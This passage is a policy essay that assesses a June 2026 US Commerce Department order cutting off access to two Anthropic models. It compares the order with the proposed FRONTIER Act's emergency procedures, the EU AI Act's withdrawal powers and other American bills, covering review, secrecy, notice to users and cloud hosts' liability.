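The bill allows too little outside review in the weeks after a provisional order. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. Except for some constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A shutdown as long as the one in June, which lasted eighteen days, could therefore begin and end without review by anyone outside the Commerce Department. If the Secretary lifted the order before making it final, most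 challenges could never reach a court.

Even the exception for constitutional claims may be too narrow. It covers claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer might accept that the power was constitutional but argue that officials had used it to punish the company for its opinions. The bill does not clearly let a court hear that argument against a provisional order, even though a free-speech claim defeated one of the two Pentagon designations.

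Judges can rule quickly. In the Parler case, the court ruled ten days after the company sued. Congress could let an order take effect immediately but require the government to show a judge its evidence within a week. It could also let a developer claim damages for an unlawful order, so the case could continue after officials lifted the order. Damages might make officials hesitate in a real emergency, so Congress would probably want to limit them to orders that no reasonable official could have thought justified.

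Gathering proof also takes skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government checks before release are effective only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers to cover, the government could perhaps test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Testing before release would also help in emergencies, since an agency that already knew a model well could judge a reported bypass much sooner.

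### Secrecy against review

Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy in June. Revealing how they knew about the suspected China-linked group might have exposed an intelligence source, and publishing the bypass would have helped other attackers. But Anthropic, which says it was never told of the suspicion, could neither rebut it nor look for the group among its own users.

Under the July bill, Congress would receive every order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The public would see final orders, possibly redacted, and the Secretary would have to explain what kind of material had been removed and why. A developer that asked for a hearing would get all the information the Secretary had relied on.

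The bill makes no explicit exception to that last rule for classified intelligence, so the Secretary might have to share secret evidence with the developer or make the case without it. Intelligence agencies would surely resist sharing it. A judge could read the evidence in private instead, but judges are poorly placed to notice technical mistakes that the developer's engineers could catch. Where there is time, clearing a few of those engineers to see the evidence seems the better compromise.

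Telling users about a cut-off raises fewer security problems, because a notice can state that a model is unavailable under a government order, and for how long, without describing a bypass. The bill's emergency section does not require such a notice or require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so customers could spend weeks relying on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

### A host that obeys or objects

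Under the July bill, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. That would probably include AWS if it kept selling a suspended model on Bedrock. It might also include a host that only rented machines to the developer, if it knew what the machines were running. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful one could bring up to ten years in prison.

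Hosts would get few rights in return. Only the developer could ask for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. A host that ignored a final order and waited for the government to sue could not argue that the order was invalid. The bill also gives hosts no protection against claims from customers who lost their service, although it gives the auditors broad immunity.

The clause could also miss the cases where a host matters most. Someone who runs stolen weights on rented machines is not acting with the developer, and a stranger running an open-weight model probably isn't either. An order against the developer would not obviously bind these customers or their hosts. So the bill would cover AWS when Anthropic was already cooperating, but perhaps not a host that was the only company able to stop the model.

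A better law would let the Secretary address an order to a host directly, and would protect the host only for doing what the order required. It would suspend the daily penalties for a few days if the host complied while it asked a court for a ruling, or if it could show that it did not know which machines to stop. The protection should not cover acting on a request. If only a written order protected a host from lawsuits, the host's safest response to an official's telephone call would be to ask for one. A neutrality statute would also encourage hosts to ask for an order.

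### The EU's powers and the American proposals

The European Union can already have AI models withdrawn from its market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate a model and then ask its provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. The Act calls this a request, but it is in effect an order, because a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

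The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. Read literally, the Act sets a vaguer test for withdrawing a model than for demanding measures against a risk. The Commission can demand such measures if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU, but it can have a model withdrawn whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". Unlike the June order, this power applies only to the EU market, although a developer that could not separate its European users might withdraw the model more widely.

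Two more American bills appeared in late 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act two weeks earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law.

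Amodei made his own proposal in an essay days before the June letter. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Test | Appeal | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | EU courts, but suing does not suspend the decision | The model's provider; a host only for its own models |
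| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing within the department; federal court in Washington after a final order | The developer, and probably a host that knowingly helps it |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before release, with independent verification | None described by Hashim and colleagues | Developers; Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on hosts |
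| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Sponsors promise "due process" | Developers; Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on hosts |
| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | The government | Unacceptable risks, in light of third-party assessment | Protection against favouritism, with no appeal body named in the passages Rozenshtein quotes | Deployment, so mainly the developer |

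MONITOR's approval system would move many disputes to the period before launch, when a refusal would not cut off existing users. It would not have prevented the June dispute, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass after the government had helped test Fable's safeguards. Any approval system still needs a procedure for handling problems discovered later.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release. Its sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary would get that authority almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Starting with the emergency power makes sense if the danger is close, but for a year and a half the Secretary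 could halt models without most of the standards and testing meant to guide the decision. The emergency power would therefore need strong safeguards of its own from the start.

Anthropic's position may have shifted since June. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. This is a critic's reading of a discussion draft, but it is a reason to treat any developer's proposals for restraining the government with some care, as well as proposals from officials who want fewer restraints on themselves.

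### The June letter against the list

| Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written order from a named authority | Lutnick sent a letter citing two legal provisions, whose reach lawyers dispute | Met in form |
| Stated evidence | He cited a risk of use by foreign military intelligence but gave no technical findings | Lacked |
| Narrowest workable target | He named two models, but covered every foreign person and every use | Mostly lacked |
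| Time limit | No expiry date appears in public accounts of the letter | Apparently lacked |
| Prompt independent review | Lutnick lifted the controls before any court ruled | Lacked |
| Equal treatment | OpenAI received no similar public order for GPT-5.5; an official said Mythos was more capable | Cannot be judged |
| Notice to users | Anthropic and the hosts told customers that evening | Lacked from the government |
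| Later publication | The public learned the terms from Anthropic and the press; the evidence is still secret | Mostly lacked |
| Protection for hosts | No host is known to have received an order, and nobody tested AWS's legal position | Cannot be judged |

The letter falls well short of these rules. The urgency of the first evening excuses some of the failures, but within a week officials could have given Anthropic a fuller explanation and set an end date without restoring anyone's access to the models.

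Another safeguard in the FRONTIER Act is a chance to fix the problem first. Sacks and the Anthropic source disagree about whether Amodei really got that chance, so outsiders can't judge whether the government met this standard. A written notice describing the fault and setting a deadline for repairing it would have left much less room for dispute.

Equal treatment is also difficult because it requires comparing models' capabilities. The Cato Institute argues that if the government feared advanced hacking ability, it should have sent letters to other developers too. R Street Institute makes a similar complaint. Whether they are right depends on how much more capable Fable 5 was than GPT-5.5. CAISI could probably have settled this by publishing both models' results on the same tests, with the dangerous details removed.

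Cut-offs would be fairer and easier to predict if they followed a standard that everyone could read beforehand. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage serious risks. Officials could treat a breach of a published framework as grounds for action, which would at least be predictable. But each company writes its own framework, so a careful developer that promised a lot could face a stricter test than a rival that promised little. The government would still need to set a minimum standard for all developers.

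In June, companies had reason to expect a lighter approach. R Street notes that President Trump had replaced a planned 90-day review of frontier models with a 30-day one, and that his executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. But Anthropic then needed a licence three days after launch.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to stop officials from improvising like this. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken wholly or substantially on that ground, perhaps even an informal demand that effectively limited its model. But Lutnick's stated ground was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that his real concern was a catastrophic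 cyberattack. A future Secretary who wanted to avoid the bill's deadlines and hearings could try citing export control again.
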